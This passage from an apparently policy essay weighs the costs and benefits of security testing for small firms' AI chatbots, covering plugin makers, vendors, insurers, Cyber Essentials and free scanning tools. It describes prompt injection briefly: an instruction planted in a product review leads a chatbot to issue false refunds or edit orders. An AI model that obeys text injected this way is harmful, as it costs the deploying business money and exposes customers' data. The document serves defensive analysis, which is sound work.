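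Some small deployers should buy a test anyway. A 30-person company whose chatbot handles medical records or moves money could easily lose more than $1.25 million. The kettle shop probably could not lose that much, because it can cap its refunds and holds little except names, addresses and orders.

### One test for a thousand sites

A test is worth far more if many sites share the flaw. Suppose 1,000 deployers like the one in the example use the same plugin, the 40% of the risk comes from a flaw in that plugin, and its maker repairs the flaw after a single test. The test would then be worth $2.4 million a year to the 1,000 sites together, or $6 million counting their customers, and seven sites would be enough to justify its price.

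Yet no single owner would pay for the test, because they would spend $15,000 to receive $2,400 in benefit, while the other 999 owners would receive the same benefit for nothing. Economists call this a free-rider problem. If all 1,000 contributed, the test would cost each of them $15, but somebody would have to organise them, and most don't know that they use the same plugin.

The $2.4 million benefit also depends on the testers finding the flaw, the maker fixing it, and every site installing the update. If the testers have only a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw and only half the sites install the update, the expected benefit to the sites falls to $120,000, still eight times the price of the test. But only one of the eight makers whose plugins had the history flaw fully fixed it. If the maker also had a one-in-eight chance of fixing the flaw, the expected benefit would fall to $15,000,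 which is what the test costs.

The plugin's maker is therefore the natural buyer. It can fix what the testers find, and it could recover the cost by charging each of the 1,000 sites an extra $1.25 a month. But site owners cannot tell a tested plugin from an untested one, the same problem buyers face in Akerlof's used-car market, so many will choose the one that costs $1.25 less. A maker that gives its plugin away cannot recover the cost this way, because it charges no monthly fee.

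Coverage can therefore be adequate without a test for every small deployer, as long as someone tests the components that many deployers share and someone checks the parts that differ between sites. For the kettle shop, those parts are its system prompt, the text it lets the chatbot read, and what each tool is allowed to do.

Checking those settings is much cheaper than a penetration test. In an afternoon, an employee could remove the lookup tool's right to edit orders, cap refunds, switch off unused tools and make sure the plugin is up to date. In the example, the firm's expected loss from chatbot incidents is $6,000 a year (3% of $200,000). If the afternoon costs $200, it pays for itself within a year by cutting that loss by just over 3%.

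A checklist would miss some flaws that arise only when the parts are combined. For example, a custom tool that looks harmless may let instructions injected into a review do real damage. Plugin makers could catch or prevent many of these flaws by testing their product in a few typical configurations and shipping it with the risky options turned off. Kim and colleagues make a related case for standard assessment methods, because many organisations that deploy AI lack the resources to design their own.

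Outside IT providers could do some of both jobs. In the UK, 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff have an outside security provider, a higher share than among large businesses. DSIT's interviewers heard of providers that had pushed clients into penetration tests. A provider with seven clients on the same plugin could justify the $15,000 test in the example. But these contracts often centre on laptops, email and the office network, and a provider may never hear about a chatbot that marketing staff added to the website.

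### Questions from customers

A security questionnaire from a large customer can give a small company that sells to businesses another reason to buy a test. If the $15,000 test is worth $2,400 in avoided losses, the other $12,600 has to come from additional profit on sales. For a contract that would bring in $50,000 of profit, the test pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by more than about 25 percentage points.

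DSIT found that 41% of large British companies required their suppliers to hold some security standard or certificate, up from 21% a year earlier. The share that required Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. These figures come from only 155 companies, so the exact increases are uncertain. One small technology company told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it".

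The kettle shop does not face such requirements, because its customers are individuals. The company that sells the shop its chatbot might, if enough of its clients ask for a test. Suppose this vendor has 1,000 small clients that each pay $300 a year. A $15,000 test pays for itself if it wins or keeps 50 of them for a year. If the clients review their suppliers at the same rate as British firms of the shop's size, 22%, then 220 of them do so, and fewer than a quarter of those would have to care about the test. The other 780 would get a tested chatbot without asking, because the vendor sells everyone the same product.

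This argument holds only if clients ask about the chatbot and act on the answer, and DSIT's findings on how firms buy software cast doubt on this. Only 22% of businesses considered security to a large extent, while 38% did not treat it as a major concern because they bought from established companies. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business noticed that its new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, pointed this out, and adopted the database anyway.

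A vendor's certificate could spare small clients from asking technical questions. AIUC-1 suits this purpose better than a SOC 2 report because AIUC tests the product by attacking it. A vendor can also spread the cost of the certificate over all its clients. But the announced holders sell mainly to other businesses, and a plugin maker whose customers never mention security would gain few sales by paying for a certificate. Even if its vendor were certified, the shop would still have to check its own refund limits.

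### What insurers ask for and what they exclude

More small firms have cyber insurance than have certificates or penetration tests. In DSIT's survey, 55% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff had some insurance against cyber risks, usually as part of a wider policy. Across businesses of all sizes, 22% did not know whether they had any, even though DSIT asked the person most responsible for security. Coverage seems to be lower in Canada. HCAMag's *Fewer than half of Canadian SMEs feel vulnerable to cyber attacks* reports a survey by the Insurance Bureau of Canada in which 22% of small and medium-sized businesses had cyber insurance and 12% had a separate policy.

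Insurance by itself gives a firm less reason to test. If a policy pays 90% of the $200,000 loss in the example, the test is worth only $240 a year to the firm, and the other $2,160 of its value goes to the insurer. The insurer could pass that on as a discount or refuse to cover untested chatbots. But it has no reason to offer a discount of more than $2,160, which is far too little to pay for the test. A sensible insurer would ask a client like the kettle shop only to cap refunds.

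Insurers have more reason to test the shared plugin. An insurer that covered 90% of the losses at just seven of the 1,000 sites would gain slightly more than $15,000 a year from a successful test and repair, even if its competitors' clients also benefited. But it would first have to know which plugins its clients use.

Most insurers probably do not know how much AI agent risk they cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes an AIUC study that found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies that were never designed for them. The industry calls this "silent" cover because the policies neither include nor exclude the risk. AIUC has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells explicit cover for AI agents, but researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities also worked on the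 study.

Insurers have started to replace silence with explicit terms. Some, including CFC, have added wording that expressly covers AI to their cyber and professional liability policies. Others can exclude it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced a form that lets insurers remove certain harms from generative AI from general liability policies. (It shares the initials ISO with the body behind ISO/IEC 42001 but has no connection with it.)

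The form covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation. It could matter to the kettle shop if the chatbot gave dangerous advice about descaling a kettle. False refunds and leaked addresses are more likely to fall under a cyber or crime policy, if the shop has one. An exclusion applies whether or not the shop has tested its chatbot. The shop then bears the loss, which raises the value of the test from $240 to $2,400 in the example, but only if the owner reads the renewal papers.

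Questions at insurance renewal could give a small deployer more reason to buy a test, because a firm can change its answers. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the broker Willis, which found that firms without documented AI governance now face refusals when they renew. Aon, a rival broker, has launched a tool that measures how mature a client's AI governance is. Both brokers sell advice on AI governance. The refusals concern professional liability insurance, which a consultancy or software company buys but a kettle shop usually does not. They are also based on missing documents, so a firm could write an AI policy, put someone in charge of it and renew its insurance while the lookup tool can still edit orders.

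The record of cyber insurance gives some idea of what to expect. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that insurance had not improved companies' security practices as hoped.

DSIT's newer figures loosely fit that conclusion. Small and large British businesses are about equally likely to have some cyber insurance (55% and 54%), but only 33% of small businesses had trained staff in security in the past year, compared with 84% of large ones. Most of the insured small firms are covered through a wider policy, and the small premium gives the insurer little reason to ask detailed questions. Comparing insured and uninsured firms of the same size would give much better evidence.

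Insurers also appear able to change behaviour by asking for something specific. A charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. Another did not think the scheme very useful but was considering the stricter version because insurers had begun to ask for it. Insurers could add a question about what a client's chatbot is allowed to do, which would cost the client almost nothing to answer.

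### Free tools and cheaper tests

Promptfoo and Garak are free to download, and a Garak scan graded by a language model costs about $20 to run, so the main expense is staff time. If setup and checking the results take 20 hours at $50 an hour, the scan costs about $1,000 and has to remove 17% of the example firm's risk to pay for itself. If the $20 were the only expense, nearly any deployer should run one.

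Many small firms have nobody to run a security test. In DSIT's survey, the person most responsible for security held an IT job in only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten staff. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, that person was most often a general office manager. The published user numbers for Promptfoo, a free testing tool, do not show how many small deployers use it. Free tools are more likely to reach a small firm through the agency that built its chatbot, which could set up the scan once and reuse it for every client.

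AI-run penetration tests take less of the client's time and can also be cheaper. Cobalt's promotional price for a largely automated test is $3,500, less than a quarter of the $15,000 in the example. At that price, the test's total benefit to the firm and others exceeds its price, but the test still costs the firm $1,100 more than the firm gains. For the firm to buy it, fines, lawsuits or contracts would have to make the firm bear about $92,000 of the $300,000 that others would lose.

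The AI that lowers the price of a test also lowers the cost of attacking small websites that were once not worth a criminal's time, which could raise the firm's risk enough to justify a test. A $3,500 test is worth buying once the firm's yearly chance of an incident exceeds about 4.4%, not far above the 3% in the example. If fixing the flaws costs another $1,500 in labor, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

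However, the $3,500 test is for an ordinary web application, not a chatbot. An automated tester may be good at finding SQL injection in the shop's order page but never try planting an instruction in a review. These sums also hold only if the $3,500 test removes as much of the risk as the $15,000 one. If it removed 20% instead of 40%, it would be worth $3,000 a year to everyone combined, and even a government would no longer have reason to pay $3,500 for it.

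### Cyber Essentials and shared public testing

Cyber Essentials is the main British attempt to give small firms a security standard they can manage. It requires basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, protection against malware, and software updates. The stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, also includes an outside technical assessment.

Cyber Essentials is growing quickly among small firms from a low base. In DSIT's survey, 12% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff said they held the certification, up from 5% a year earlier. Only 2% of all businesses reported having the Plus version. Guidance alone seems to have a weaker effect, since 46% of the businesses that recalled seeing government advice on security had done nothing about it.

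None of the five areas covers what a chatbot does when a review contains an instruction to issue a refund. A firm could pass with a chatbot that any visitor can hijack. Some of the controls would still help indirectly. The rule on updates, for example, would get a plugin maker's fix onto the site, and only 34% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Limits on user access follow the same principle as limits on a chatbot's tools, but an assessor checking staff accounts may not think to apply it to the chatbot's order lookup.

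The government could add a few questions about AI agents to the scheme: what actions the chatbot can take, whether each tool has more access than it needs, and whether text from strangers can reach the model. ETSI's standard already has suitable wording on permissions. Only firms that apply to the scheme would answer the extra questions, and every addition makes the scheme less attractive to a business with ten staff. One manufacturer told DSIT that it already could not qualify because its machines run on old software.

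A public body could also pay for tests of shared plugins directly, which would avoid the free-rider problem. At $15,000 each, testing all 17 plugins in the 10,000-site study would cost $255,000, or roughly $15 for each of the about 17,500 sites that had them in April 2025. US government bodies have already funded something close to this by helping to pay for the study, but most makers of the affected plugins left the history flaw in place. A public testing programme would need some leverage over plugin makers, such as an agreement with the operators of plugin directories to withdraw any plugin whose maker ignores a serious finding for 90 days.
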